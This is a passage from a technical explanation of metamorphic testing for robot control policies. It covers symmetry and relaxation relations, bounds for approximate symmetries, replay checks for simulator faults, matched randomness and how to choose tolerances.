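To call a failure avoidable, the tester needs a controller that does better, as *Debugging a Policy* also requires. Here, the symmetry supplies one:

π′(x) = gπ(g⁻¹x).

This controller, π′, turns the scene back in its calculations, finds the action π would take there, and turns that action forward again. From gs, it succeeds with probability 0.96, the same as π from s. If the tester can compute the turned-back observations, they can run π′ to confirm this. If the controller works from camera images, the bound is certain only relative to controllers that can access the full state.

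With more than two versions of the scene, the tester can compare the arm's success in each with its success in the best one. If the arm succeeds with probabilities 0.96, 0.71, 0.93 and 0.90 after turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, it falls short of the best possible probability by at least 0, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.06. These numbers describe whole runs, so the tester still has to find out which actions caused the shortfall.

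### Harder and easier versions of a task

The same reasoning works if the second version of the task is easier than the first. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) say that a state t relaxes a state s if, for every controller that starts in s, some controller that starts in t succeeds whenever the first one does. In one of their examples, a car drives on a two-lane road among other cars, and t is s with one of the other cars removed. Any driving decisions that avoid a crash in s also avoid one in t.

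Let F^π(s) be the probability that the controller π fails from s, and F*(s) the lowest failure probability that any controller can achieve. If t relaxes s, then F*(t) ≤ F*(s). Now suppose that the controller fails more often in the easier state:

F^π(t) > F^π(s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t).

If the controller fails more often in the easier state, t, than in the harder one, it fails more often in t than it has to, which proves a fault. More failures in the harder state don't prove a fault, because the extra failures may be unavoidable.

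A symmetry is a relaxation in both directions, provided that the definition of failure is symmetric too. For any controller π, the controller π′ fails from gs exactly as often as π fails from s, so gs is at least as easy as s. The inverse g⁻¹ is also a symmetry, so s is at least as easy as gs. The tester can therefore draw a conclusion if the controller does worse from either state. Eniser and colleagues recommend small relaxations, because a controller that copes with s is unlikely to fail in a much easier state. A symmetry avoids this problem because it doesn't make the task easier.

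Eniser and colleagues also tried an action-level rule for comparison. If the controller succeeds in the harder state, the rule requires it to choose the same first action in the easier one. They note that this rule can wrongly report a fault, because the original action still works in the easier state but other actions may work too. For example, if the easier state has one less car on the road, a driving controller may safely change lanes sooner.

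Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, extend the argument from "easier" to "easier by how much". They work with planning problems without chance, in which every action has a cost. Let h*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from s and c^π(s) the cost of the controller's plan. The tester needs a number D(s, t) that is no greater than h*(s) − h*(t), the true saving from starting in t instead of s. If

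c^π(s) − c^π(t) < D(s, t),

the controller's plan from t costs more than necessary. For a symmetry, D(s, gs) and D(gs, s) are both 0. D can also be negative, which means that t may be harder than s, but only by a limited amount.

A negative D allows some tests that move only the goal. In the flat-floor scene, moving the goal from (6, 4) to (6, 6) changes the task, but nothing stands between the two points. A robot that has reached the old goal can drive 2 metres further to the new one, so the shortest path grows by at most 2 metres. Suppose that only distance counts and that the robot can turn on the spot. If it drives 5.3 metres to the old goal in one run and 8 metres to the new one in the other, the second path is at least 0.7 metres longer than necessary, because a path of 7.3 metres was available.

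### A bad decision or bad luck?

A random seed is a number that fixes all the chance events in a simulation, so that the tester can repeat a run exactly. Eniser and colleagues use seeds to distinguish two kinds of fault:

- A controller has a fault in expectation in state s if it fails from s with a higher probability than the best controller does.
- It has a seed-specific fault if its run from s fails under one particular seed, and some other controller would have succeeded under the same seed.

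A seed-specific fault need not be a fault in expectation. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors. People block the left one in 1% of runs and the right one in 40%, and the robot can't see which is free until it is too late to turn back. Going left is the best decision. Under a seed that blocks only the left corridor, a robot that goes left fails and one that goes right succeeds, so the failure is a seed-specific fault, but it is due to bad luck. A robot that always goes right has a fault in expectation, although it succeeds under every seed that leaves the right corridor free.

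If nothing is random, the two definitions are equivalent. One successful source run proves that success is possible from gs, so if the follow-up run fails, the failure was avoidable. When outcomes are random, seed-specific faults are quicker to find than faults in expectation, because the tester needs only one run from each state. Eniser and colleagues used 50 runs to estimate each failure probability, and found that most of the seed-specific faults their method detected were also faults in expectation.

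When the tester uses a symmetry, the same seed need not produce corresponding chance events in the two runs, even though corresponding events are equally likely under the equation for P. For example, a seed may produce a push from the west in both runs. If the tester has turned the scene 90 degrees anticlockwise, the push in the follow-up run should come from the south. The uncorrected push may make success impossible in that run, so a failure there does not prove even a seed-specific fault. The tester has to either transform the chance events along with the scene or compare averages over many runs, for which the equation for P is enough.

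A disagreement between a single pair of runs proves very little if chance events in the two runs are independent. A controller that succeeds with probability 0.9 in both the original and the transformed task will still succeed in one run and fail in the other in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs.

### Faults that both runs share

Since V*(gs) = V*(s), the difference between the two average returns equals the difference between the two shortfalls, so equal shortfalls cancel out. An arm that succeeds half the time in both scenes passes the test, even if the best controller would succeed 99 times in 100. So does a robot that brakes too late for every obstacle, whatever the obstacle's direction. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, describe test oracles for controllers as sufficient criteria for a fault, so a controller can have a fault without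 meeting them.

A stricter relation doesn't solve this problem. A robot that never moves satisfies the relations at all three levels, because turning or mirroring the command "stay still" gives the same command. On the mirror axis, this robot passes the action-level relation, while one that steers round the obstacle and reaches the goal fails it.

A wrong reward can also go undetected if it is symmetric. If the spacecraft described by Gross and colleagues crashes because its reward favours fast landings, its mirrored descent ends in the same crash with the same return. Both symmetry equations hold, and the spacecraft may even have no shortfall, because V* is the best return under the wrong reward. A wrong reward can make a violation misleading too. If the spacecraft lands gently in the follow-up run but loses reward for being slow, the outcome-level test finds a shortfall in the safer run.

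But the tester can use a different reward from the one used in training, because the bound holds for any reward that satisfies the symmetry equation for R. One such reward is 1 for touching down at less than two metres per second and 0 otherwise. The gentle landing then scores 1 and the crash scores 0, so the test finds the shortfall in the run that crashed. If the spacecraft crashes in both runs, both score 0 and the test still passes.

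## How can a tester find out whether the symmetry really holds?

Before interpreting a violation, the tester needs a validity check to confirm that the symmetry holds for the tested case. For example, if a quarter turn pushes the arm's base joint against its stop, the arm may be unable to reach the apple, so a failed follow-up run is not evidence against the controller. The bounds on a controller's shortfall also hold only where the two symmetry equations do.

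### What breaks a symmetry

Most features that break the symmetry break it for only some transformations. In the table below, the tester transforms the robot and the objects but leaves the listed feature unchanged.

| Feature left as it was | Transformations it breaks | Transformations that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Tilts; turning the scene upside down | Turns about a vertical axis, shifts, reflections in a vertical plane |
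| Walls and workspace edges | Shifts; turns that don't map the enclosure onto itself | In a square pen, quarter and half turns about the centre, and reflections |
| Fixed robot base | Shifts; turns about any axis not through the base | Turns about the vertical axis through the base, if the first joint turns about it |
| Joint limits | Turns that take a joint past its stop | Turns that keep the whole path within the limits |
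| Unequal motors or limbs | Reflections; exchanges of limbs | Turns and shifts of the whole robot |
| Uneven friction | Shifts and turns onto a different surface | Shifts within a uniform patch; half turns, if friction is equal back and forth |
| Fixed camera | Most turns and shifts, as seen in the images | The same turns and shifts, for a controller that receives positions |
| Light from one side | Turns and most reflections, as seen in the images | Shifts, if the lamp is far away |
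| Reward for moving north | Turns; reflections that exchange north and south | Shifts; reflections that exchange east and west |

A tester can often restore a symmetry by also transforming the feature that breaks it. In *Symmetry Detection in Trajectory Data for More Meaningful Reinforcement Learning Representations*, D'Alonzo and Russell (2022) rotated the wind together with a simulated drone. When they rotated both about the vertical axis, a neural network could not distinguish the resulting flights from the originals. Tilted flights were easy to distinguish because gravity still pointed down. Their other robot was an arm in the middle of a square pen, pushing a ball. Reflections and rotations by 90 or 180 degrees preserved its random movements. Translations did not, and neither did rotations by 45, 60 or 120 degrees, because these changes can put the ball outside the pen or alter how it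 bounces off a wall.

A tester has to check joint limits along the whole path. Suppose the base joint can turn 170 degrees either way, and the source run uses angles between 60 and 100 degrees. Rotating the path a quarter turn anticlockwise would require angles of 150 to 190 degrees, some of which the joint can't reach. Rotating it a quarter turn clockwise would require angles of −30 to 10 degrees, which are within the limits.

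A robot with unequal limbs can still have a reflection symmetry. Abreu and colleagues call such imbalances symmetry perturbations and note that the right counterpart of an action may differ from its mirror image. If the left motor is weaker, for example, it may need a larger command to produce the mirrored movement. A shorter arm is harder to handle, because no command lets it reach as far as the longer one. If the robot carries a load, the reflection must also move the load to the other side. *ReACT* (2026), a paper on humanoids with uneven loads, adds that a controller can respect this reflection perfectly and still track its commanded speed differently with and without a load.

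With a fixed camera, the tester has to rotate the scene itself, because rotating the pixels of the original image usually gives a picture the camera could never have taken.

### How much asymmetry can a test tolerate?

Many real tasks are only roughly symmetric. Road layouts are one case, which *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) treats by allowing a limited error in each symmetry equation. For a transformation g, let

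e_R = max |R(gs, ga) − R(s, a)|

e_P = max ½ Σₛ′ |P(gs′ | gs, ga) − P(s′ | s, a)|,

where each maximum runs over all states and actions. The second quantity is a total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. If e_P is 0.001, chance events in the two versions can be paired so that the next states correspond in at least 999 cases out of 1,000.

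Chang and colleagues measure the same two mismatches by comparing the real task with an artificial, exactly symmetric one, which they make by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over all versions of the task. For each state and action, the reward discrepancy and transition discrepancy are the distances between the real task and the averaged one. The symmetry holds at that state and action if both are 0. For a reflection, each discrepancy is half the direct difference between the original and its mirror image.

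The direct differences lead to a bound on how far the best returns can diverge. Let D be the range of the reward, its maximum minus its minimum, and let Δ be the largest value of |V*(gs) − V*(s)| over all states. For any action a,

Q*(gs, ga) − Q*(s, a) = [R(gs, ga) − R(s, a)]

+ γ Σₛ′ P(gs′ | gs, ga) [V*(gs′) − V*(s′)]

+ γ Σₛ′ [P(gs′ | gs, ga) − P(s′ | s, a)] V*(s′).

The first line is at most e_R in size, and the second is at most γΔ. For the third, note that V* has a range of at most D/(1 − γ), because even a reward at its maximum for ever adds up to only 1/(1 − γ) times that maximum. Two distributions at distance e_P can differ in the average of any quantity by at most e_P times its range, so the third line is at most γ e_P D/(1 − γ). If the values of corresponding actions differ by no more than some amount, the values of the best actions don't either. Hence

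Δ ≤ e_R + γΔ + γ e_P D/(1 − γ),

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ [e_R + γ e_P D/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, D = 1, e_R = 0 and e_P = 0.001, the returns span a scale of 100 and the bound is (0.99 × 0.001 × 100)/0.01 = 9.9. A mismatch in one transition per thousand can therefore shift the best return by almost a tenth of the scale. (Chang and colleagues' bound, applied to a reflection with rewards from 0 to 1, gives 19.8, because it takes a detour through the averaged task and uses the largest return instead of the range.)

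The tester has to subtract this allowance from the observed difference:

V*(gs) − V^π(gs) ≥ V^π(s) − V^π(gs) − Δ.

A difference of 8 points is then too small to prove a shortfall, but a difference of 25 points proves one of at least 15.1 points. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the same argument adds at most e_P times the range of the return to the allowance at each step. If the apple task lasts 50 steps and e_P is 0.001, the allowance is 0.05. The arm succeeded with probability 0.96 in one scene and 0.71 in the other, so at least 0.20 of its failure probability in the second scene is still avoidable.

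### How a local error spreads

Both maxima cover the whole task, so a single wall can make the bound useless. If an action moves the robot forward in the original scene but into a wall in the transformed one, e_P is 1 and the allowance exceeds the entire scale of returns. That allowance may be far too large when the robot starts a long way from the wall.

Chang and colleagues computed the actual effect in a small grid world. They rotated the goal by 90 degrees, left the obstacles in place, and compared the best return from each cell with that from its rotated counterpart. The relative differences were largest around the obstacles and shrank gradually with distance. Each round of value iteration carries an error at an obstacle one cell further out and multiplies it by the discount factor γ.

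If no controller can reach an asymmetric part of the task, such as a wall, in fewer than k steps, the allowance is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, that factor is still 0.61 after 50 steps. Starting farther from the wall therefore reduces the allowance only slowly, and a tester does better to choose starting states from which the run ends before the robot could reach the wall.

Total variation also penalises tiny displacements heavily. In a simulator without randomness, two next states that differ by a micrometre are different outcomes, so e_P is 1. *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures the mismatch by its effect on a chosen class of functions of the state. If the class contains only smooth functions, a difference of a micrometre adds little to the mismatch. The resulting bound again grows in proportion to the mismatch, and more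 steeply when future rewards are given more weight. But smoothness is a poor assumption at contact, where a micrometre can determine whether a fingertip catches the apple or slips off it.

### Replaying the actions

The tester can compare the physics of the two scenes directly, without letting the controller make any decisions in the second. The one-step version works as follows:

1. Record the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and the rewards of a run.
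2. Set the simulator to gsₜ and apply gaₜ for one step.
3. Compare the new state with gsₜ₊₁, the new reward with the recorded one, and whether each run has ended.
4. Repeat for every t.

The controller can't cause a mismatch, so the cause must be the simulator, the task, or an error in the tester's own code for g, such as a missing sign in a reflected angular velocity. The timing of the mismatch helps to identify which. A mismatch at every step suggests an error in the code, and one that begins when the gripper touches the apple suggests a problem with the contact physics.

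The one-step version covers only the states and actions in the recording, so the tester should add random actions and deliberate pushes towards walls and joint limits. Detecting rare events takes many repetitions. If a gripper slips with probability 0.001 in one scene and never in the other, the tester needs about 3,000 trials in the first scene for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip. The tester must also restore the simulator's complete state, which may include motor delays, timers and forces left over from the previous step.

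In the whole-run version, the tester sets the simulator to gs₀ and plays back ga₀, ga₁, ga₂ and so on without resetting the state between steps. This exposes small errors that accumulate. A drift of 0.01 millimetres per step might pass a one-step tolerance but adds up to five millimetres after 500 steps. The whole-run version also exposes hidden variables that a reset at every step would have overwritten.

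Comparing whole runs is less reliable when the system is chaotic, because tiny errors grow quickly. If a rounding error of 10⁻¹² metres doubles every ten steps, it reaches about a millimetre after 300 steps, even though the physics is exactly symmetric. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) could compare two simulator releases only for a limited time because chaos amplified the differences in a simulated double pendulum balanced on a cart. If the one-step results match, a mismatch over the whole run is therefore weak evidence against the symmetry.

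A successful replay can show that the controller's failure was avoidable, whether or not the symmetry holds anywhere else in the task. Suppose the simulator has no randomness and both the source run and the replay lift the apple, but the controller fails in the transformed scene. The replay shows that success was possible from gs₀. If chaotic dynamics make the replay fail, the tester can run the controller π′ described above, which transforms each observation back before choosing an action and can correct small deviations as they arise.

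### When the simulator is at fault

Suppose a simulator miscalculates contacts on one side of a gripper. The apple slips in the follow-up run, the two returns differ, and the tester wrongly reports a fault in the controller. Physics engines do contain such errors. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) tested four engines, including products from Google and NVIDIA, with 10,000 inputs in each of eight settings. In about 20 days it found 5,932 inputs that produced wrong results without a crash. The number of separate bugs is smaller, since many inputs can trigger the same one.

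PHYFU's main test uses the law of mechanics that, under fixed forces, two different initial states can't lead to the same final state. If they do in the simulator, the simulator is wrong. The law holds only for deterministic, non-chaotic motion without friction. With friction, two pucks pushed at different speeds from different places can stop at the same point, so the test doesn't suit a gripper that holds an apple by friction.

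Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael check equations that every correct state or run must satisfy. The squared sine and cosine of a joint angle must add up to 1, a rigid link must keep its length, and a frictionless pendulum without a motor must keep its energy. The researchers inserted fifteen faults into simulators. With noise-free observations, their method identified the violated equation every time and raised no false alarms. Seven of the faults were a single wrong parameter, such as a mass, and the method correctly identified that parameter each time. A plain comparison of paired runs also detected all fifteen faults but couldn't locate them.

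A comparison of 350 pairs of simulator releases across eleven environments found no change in the physics, but it did find an older defect in Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. Reacher's observations included out-of-date positions calculated from the joint angles. A controller that acted oddly on these observations might have been responding correctly to wrong data.

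Equations of this kind catch errors that a replay misses. If a simulator gives a link a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0, the mass is wrong in both scenes and the replay still matches exactly. The metamorphic test remains valid because it needs only the symmetry, but its result applies to a robot with the wrong mass. A simulator can also conserve energy in both scenes and still break the symmetry, for example by putting a wall in the wrong place.

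### Accepting, conditioning or rejecting a relation

Researchers in other fields have turned validity checks into explicit decisions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested neural networks that predict the flow of a fluid round a cylinder. They accept a relation only if it has a physical or software basis, its preconditions hold, the boundaries and outputs still correspond after the transformation, and the tolerance is larger than the error of the measurement itself. Each candidate then receives one of four decisions, which carry over to the robot arm:

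- **Accept it as a test.** The apple and the arm turn together, every joint stays within its limits, and the replay agrees up to rounding.
- **Keep it as a stress test.** The table slopes slightly, so the symmetry is only approximate. A large difference is worth investigating but doesn't by itself prove a fault.
- **Reject it.** The turn takes the apple out of reach.
- **Defer it.** The tester can't restore the gripper's internal state and so can't carry out the replay.

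The fluid study shows why the second decision needs care. The cylinder was 7.2 millimetres off centre, and the grid points had no exact mirror images, so Li and colleagues kept reflection only as a stress test. The network violated it in all ten frames of a pilot run, with a median discrepancy about four times the error that the mismatched grid could explain. But the mismatch could also have inflated the discrepancy, so the cause remained unclear. They then built symmetric grids without a cylinder, on which reflection was exact, and the network failed there too. This shows that the network doesn't respect reflection, although these grids were unlike its training data.

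They also accepted shifts for a model of a region whose opposite edges join up, but rejected them for a model with fixed values at its edges. Similarly, shifts would be valid for a robot on an unbounded floor but not for one in a walled pen.

*Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) tests models that predict the cheapest way to run the generators of an electricity grid. A conventional solver can solve the same problem more slowly, so the paper uses one to check every pair of test cases. A pair enters the test only if the solver succeeds on both versions, the two costs agree to within one part in a billion after allowing for any expected change, and a separate program confirms that the solutions meet the physical constraints. Of 6,385 pairs, 6,370 qualified.

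The same study applied the method to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Adding a city halfway along one leg of the best trip should not change the best route, but the solver rounds distances to whole numbers, which can break this relation. Although the solver certified the best trip for both versions every time, the tester also had to confirm that the two solutions corresponded. With 20, 50 and 100 cities, only 687, 640 and 578 of 1,000 pairs qualified.

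Such checks can also exclude valid pairs. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026), the solver converged on all 162 pairs of control problems, but the researchers withheld one of 18 combinations of grid and relation because the costs differed by 7.26 parts in a billion. The relation, which splits one generator into two equivalent halves, is provably valid. Nair and colleagues attribute such rejections to variation in the solver.

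For most robot tasks, no solver can prove what the best achievable return is. An ordinary motion planner can look for a good path in both scenes, but it may do better in one by luck. In Nair and colleagues' study of delivery routes, a heuristic solver returned different costs for about 4% of equivalent problems. Disagreement between the two planned paths is therefore a reason to look closer, but the replay is a more direct check.

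Testers need a separate limit for differences caused by rounding. Nair and colleagues repeated borderline comparisons in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. In 36 of 53 combinations of model and relation, the discrepancies shrank with the extra precision, which showed that they were rounding errors. In the other 17, they hardly changed. Nair and colleagues set their thresholds before the audit. Robot testers should likewise decide whether the symmetry is valid before they run the tests, because after a surprising violation it is easy to find some small asymmetry to blame.

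### Symmetries learned from data

When nobody can write g down, a program can try to learn it from recordings. D'Alonzo and Russell tested a list of candidates by applying each one to recorded runs and training a neural network to tell the transformed runs from the originals. They counted a candidate as a symmetry if the network's accuracy was near 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Their results also show how the method can mislead. In the square pen, random movements transformed by random angles gave an accuracy of 51%, although the pen isn't symmetric under most of those angles. With recordings of two trained controllers, which bounced the ball off the walls, the accuracy rose to 64% and 58%. The random recordings contained too little evidence of the asymmetry.

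One of the two trained controllers tended to move the arm anticlockwise. The pen itself is symmetric under reflection, but because of this bias the network distinguished the controller's reflected runs from the originals with 55–56% accuracy. A tester who inferred the symmetries from those recordings would have dropped reflection from the list, and with it the test that could expose the bias.

Chang and colleagues look for places where a known symmetry fails. They train two programs to predict the next state, but require only one to respect the symmetry. Both can predict well where the symmetry holds, but near an obstacle that breaks it, the constrained program can't, so their predictions disagree. The tester can use these disagreements to map doubtful regions, but needs a rough idea of how common the failures are to set the threshold for calling a region doubtful.

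In *MIRROR*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a program to learn how images and robot commands change together. The user specifies the group of transformations, such as turns in the plane of the table. Each training record covers a single step and consists of an image, a command, the next image and a reward. The program learns to transform these records until a second network can't distinguish the results from real records. Training also penalises transformations that don't combine properly, since two quarter turns should equal a half turn. On four simulated tasks, with 100,000 training records each, the average error in combining transformations was 0.72, compared with 1.84 for the better of two earlier methods. An exact symmetry would score 0.

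Liu and colleagues note that a learned "90-degree" transformation need not be a geometric turn by 90 degrees. For a metamorphic test, the program must at least turn the image and the command by the same angle. If it turns the image by 90 degrees but the command by 80, a perfectly equivariant controller will appear to be ten degrees off. If the recordings contain only one orientation of the scene, the program may learn to leave everything unchanged, which makes the source and follow-up tests identical, so any deterministic controller passes.

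The training signal used to learn a symmetry also matters. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents a method for learning pairs of transformations, one for a network's internal features and one for its actions, under which the network's own value estimates agree. This can help training, but using it to test the same network would be circular. If the network wrongly rates every grasp from the left as poor, the learned relation may incorporate that error.

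A tester can treat a learned relation as a candidate and check it on fresh recordings from random actions, using the replay where possible. The replay is usually not possible for image-based relations, because a program like MIRROR produces a transformed picture, while a follow-up run needs a physical scene with an apple in a definite place. Without that scene, the tester can compare only single actions, which leads to false alarms.

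## How is the test run, and how large a difference counts?

Once a transformation has passed its validity check, the tester can use it to compare runs. In a simulator, the procedure has nine steps:

1. Choose the source states, before seeing how the controller performs from them.
2. Choose a transformation g that is valid for those states.
3. Apply g to the complete starting condition, including velocities, forces, the goal and any random disturbances.
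4. Clear the controller's memory before every run.
5. Run the controller on the original task and on the transformed one.
6. Map the second result back with g⁻¹, so that both results are in the same coordinates.
7. Compare the results, with a measure and a tolerance chosen beforehand.
8. Repeat the comparison from many source states, and several times from each.
9. Investigate the violations.

For their fluid tests, Li and colleagues fill in a card for each relation, listing the source cases, the transformation, its preconditions, the tolerance and the cases to exclude. Besides "pass" and "fail", their verdicts include "skip" and "inconclusive". A robot tester needs these two extra verdicts as well, for example when the simulator crashes halfway through a run.

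### Preparing the two runs

To measure how often a controller does worse in the transformed task, the tester should choose source states that fairly represent the situations the robot will meet. Random sampling does this but can leave gaps. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots with real-world data, instead uses Sobol points, which cover the space of starting states more evenly and give a less variable estimate of the success rate.

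Keeping only the states from which the source run succeeded biases the test. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran a VLA model several times on the same simulated tasks. On a task in which the robot hits a block with a hammer, 36.8% of successful runs failed when repeated. A tester who kept only the successes would therefore see about 37% of the follow-up runs fail even if the transformation made no difference. Testers can avoid this bias by keeping all the states, or by repeating the source run after selecting them.

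The starting condition includes more than the visible scene. *Simulation*, a page in the manual for the MuJoCo physics simulator, lists positions, velocities, the internal state of the motors, buffers of delayed commands and sensor readings, the clock, and forces applied from outside. It also lists the accelerations from the previous step, which the simulator uses as a first guess for the next one. When the scene is rotated, the clock stays the same, but the forces and accelerations must rotate too because they have directions. Starting both runs from a fresh reset avoids most of this work, because the buffers are then empty.

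The controller may store recent observations, or the unused part of a block of motor commands. If these carry over from the source run, the follow-up run begins with commands meant for the old scene. According to the documentation that Mintlify hosts for LeRobot, a robot-learning library, users should call a reset function at the start of each episode to clear the queues that hold them.

The low-level software that drives the joints can also retain state from one trial to the next. In *Possible engine bug between trials*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, a user reports that an arm lunged after a reset, before the learned controller had sent any command. According to the post, the low-level controller had stored a target from before the reset, about 170 millimetres from the arm's new position. A tester can check for retained state by running the follow-up first in half of the pairs and seeing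 whether the results depend on the order.

If a test starts in the middle of a run, the controller needs a transformed memory instead of an empty one. The tester can transform a list of past observations directly. There is usually no rule for transforming a neural network's hidden state, but the tester can rebuild it by clearing it and feeding the network the transformed observations in order.

### Rotating the wind

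Reusing a random seed repeats a disturbance but does not rotate it with the scene. Suppose a robot is driving east and the seed produces a wind of (3, 0), which blows east at 3 metres per second, from behind the robot. After the scene is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, the robot drives north and the same wind hits it from the left. The wind must also be rotated, to (0, 3), so that it still blows from behind.

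The tester can record the random events of the source run and transform them for the follow-up run. The tester rotates wind, pushes and errors in measured positions with the scene, but leaves delays and the chance that the camera drops a frame unchanged. Nair and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of the input, which removes chance from the comparison between each pair of tests.

Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If the gripper touches the apple one step earlier in the follow-up run and the simulator draws an extra number for the contact, every later event gets a different number than it did in the first run. Using a separate sequence for each kind of disturbance, indexed by time step, prevents this.

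If a controller samples its actions at random, the test should also fix the controller's random numbers. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, three runs with the same seed gave inconsistent outcomes on 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task, even though the simulator was deterministic. When the researchers also fixed the controller's random numbers, three repeats agreed on all 100 seeds they tried. If such a controller outputs velocities in floor coordinates, the test should rotate the noise in its actions along with the scene. The rotated noise is as likely as the original if its spread is the same in every direction.

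Matching the random events reduces the number of runs the tester needs. For the returns X and Y of the two runs,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

A gust that lowers both returns increases their covariance, which makes the difference between them less variable. If the wind is equally likely to blow in every direction, the tester can also use independent winds and average over more runs. Averaging doesn't help if the wind usually blows from the west, because the wind in the follow-up task must then usually blow from the south.

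### Why nearly identical runs separate

Even with matched randomness, two corresponding runs rarely stay exactly equal. On a computer, the cosine of 90 degrees comes out as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0, so the rotated positions are slightly wrong. Contact can turn such an error into a visible difference, such as a missed grasp. Feedback can then widen the difference, because the controller receives a different image and sends different commands, or shrink it if the controller steers back towards the same path.

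Some simulators don't reproduce their own runs. *PhysLDM* (2026) describes dropping a soft tennis racket five times, with byte-identical inputs, in a simulator that runs on a graphics processor. The processor adds numbers in a different order each time, and the motion of soft objects can magnify the resulting rounding errors into large differences. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a ball into a stack of 27 cubes in several such simulators, with 16 identical copies of the scene running in parallel. They report significant variation between copies and between runs.

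When the Gazebo simulator is used with the Robot Operating System, timing adds to the variation. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) list delayed messages and changes in how long the neural network takes to compute an action. If a command arrives a few milliseconds late, the robot has already moved.

The tester therefore needs to run the source task more than once to get a baseline. On the hammer task, two runs from the same seed disagreed about 40% of the time. If 40% of source and follow-up pairs also disagree, the transformation has added no disagreement beyond the ordinary variation between runs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) applies the same idea to paths by measuring how far repeated runs of a driving simulator deviate and comparing the largest deviation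 with what the test can tolerate.

The baseline runs should take place alongside the follow-up runs. Sheng and colleagues launched the same 324 runs of the hammer task eleven times with identical code, and the success rates spanned 14.5 percentage points. If the runs were independent, chance alone would have produced a range of about nine points. A tester who ran all the source tasks in one launch and all the follow-up tasks in another could mistake variation between launches for an effect of the rotation.

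### Which difference should the tester measure?

Suppose a robot has to get from (0, 0) to within 0.1 metres of (4, 0), with a small obstacle halfway. It earns 1 for arriving and loses 0.1 for every second until it arrives or ten seconds have passed. In the source run, it passes the obstacle on the left, reaching (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) after one, two and three seconds, and (4, 0) after four. The run's return is 0.6. The table compares this run with three possible follow-up runs, each mapped back.

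| Follow-up run | Final-position error (m) | Largest pointwise distance (m) | Fréchet distance (m) | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits two seconds, then takes the same path | 0 | 2.24 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Passes the obstacle on the right, equally fast | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Takes the same path but stops 0.2 m short | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | No |

The final-position error compares only where the runs end. The pointwise distance compares the two robots' positions at each moment, so it is large for the robot that waits. The Fréchet distance removes the effect of timing. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Each may slow down or stop, but neither may go back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. In symbols, for paths p and q,

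F(p, q) = min over α, β of maxₜ |p(α(t)) − q(β(t))|,

where α and β are timetables that run from the start of each path to its end without going backwards. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the best timetables approach.)

The robot that stops short has the smallest pointwise distance of the three and a Fréchet distance of only 0.2 metres, but it is the only one that fails. The robot that passes on the right has a path difference of two metres without any loss of return or success. Path distances help show how two runs diverged, but the return and the success rate show whether the divergence mattered. These two measures can also disagree, since the robot that waits succeeds but gets a lower return.

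An average can conceal a brief but serious deviation. In Nair and colleagues' study of electricity grids, a test based only on the mean discrepancy would have missed 12 failures in individual components. Similarly, a robot arm could have an average path distance of one centimetre even if it swung 30 centimetres off course for a moment.

### How to choose the tolerance

The most direct way to set a tolerance is to take it from the task. If a peg must end up within two millimetres of the centre of a hole, a difference between runs matters when it puts one of them outside that limit. This assumes that somebody knows the requirement and that the chosen measure captures it. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) recommends that domain experts set the limits, with stricter ones where safety is at stake.

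A tolerance can also come from repeated runs. For example, the tester can repeat a source run 19 times, measure how far each repeat is from the original, and use the largest distance as the tolerance. If the follow-up run differs from the source only by ordinary variation, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the tolerance. Over 200 tasks, that gives about ten false alarms. Because this method assumes that ordinary variation is acceptable, an erratic controller gets a wide tolerance and passes easily.

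Training a threshold on mutants (deliberately damaged copies of the controller), as in *MDPMORPH*, relies on the original being correct and the inserted faults resembling real ones. If the mutants all steer wildly, the threshold may be too wide to catch a slight pull to the left. The tester should check the threshold on mutants that were not used to set it.

As Li and colleagues require, none of these tolerances may be smaller than the measurement error. For example, if a camera locates an apple to within five millimetres, a tolerance of two millimetres is too small.

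For paths, a result by Nair and colleagues shows how much of a difference the existence of several good answers can explain. Let D be the largest distance between any two best paths, and δ the distance between the source path and the follow-up path after mapping it back. If the two paths lie e₁ and e₂ away from their nearest best paths, then δ ≤ e₁ + D + e₂, so at least one of them is

(δ − D)/2

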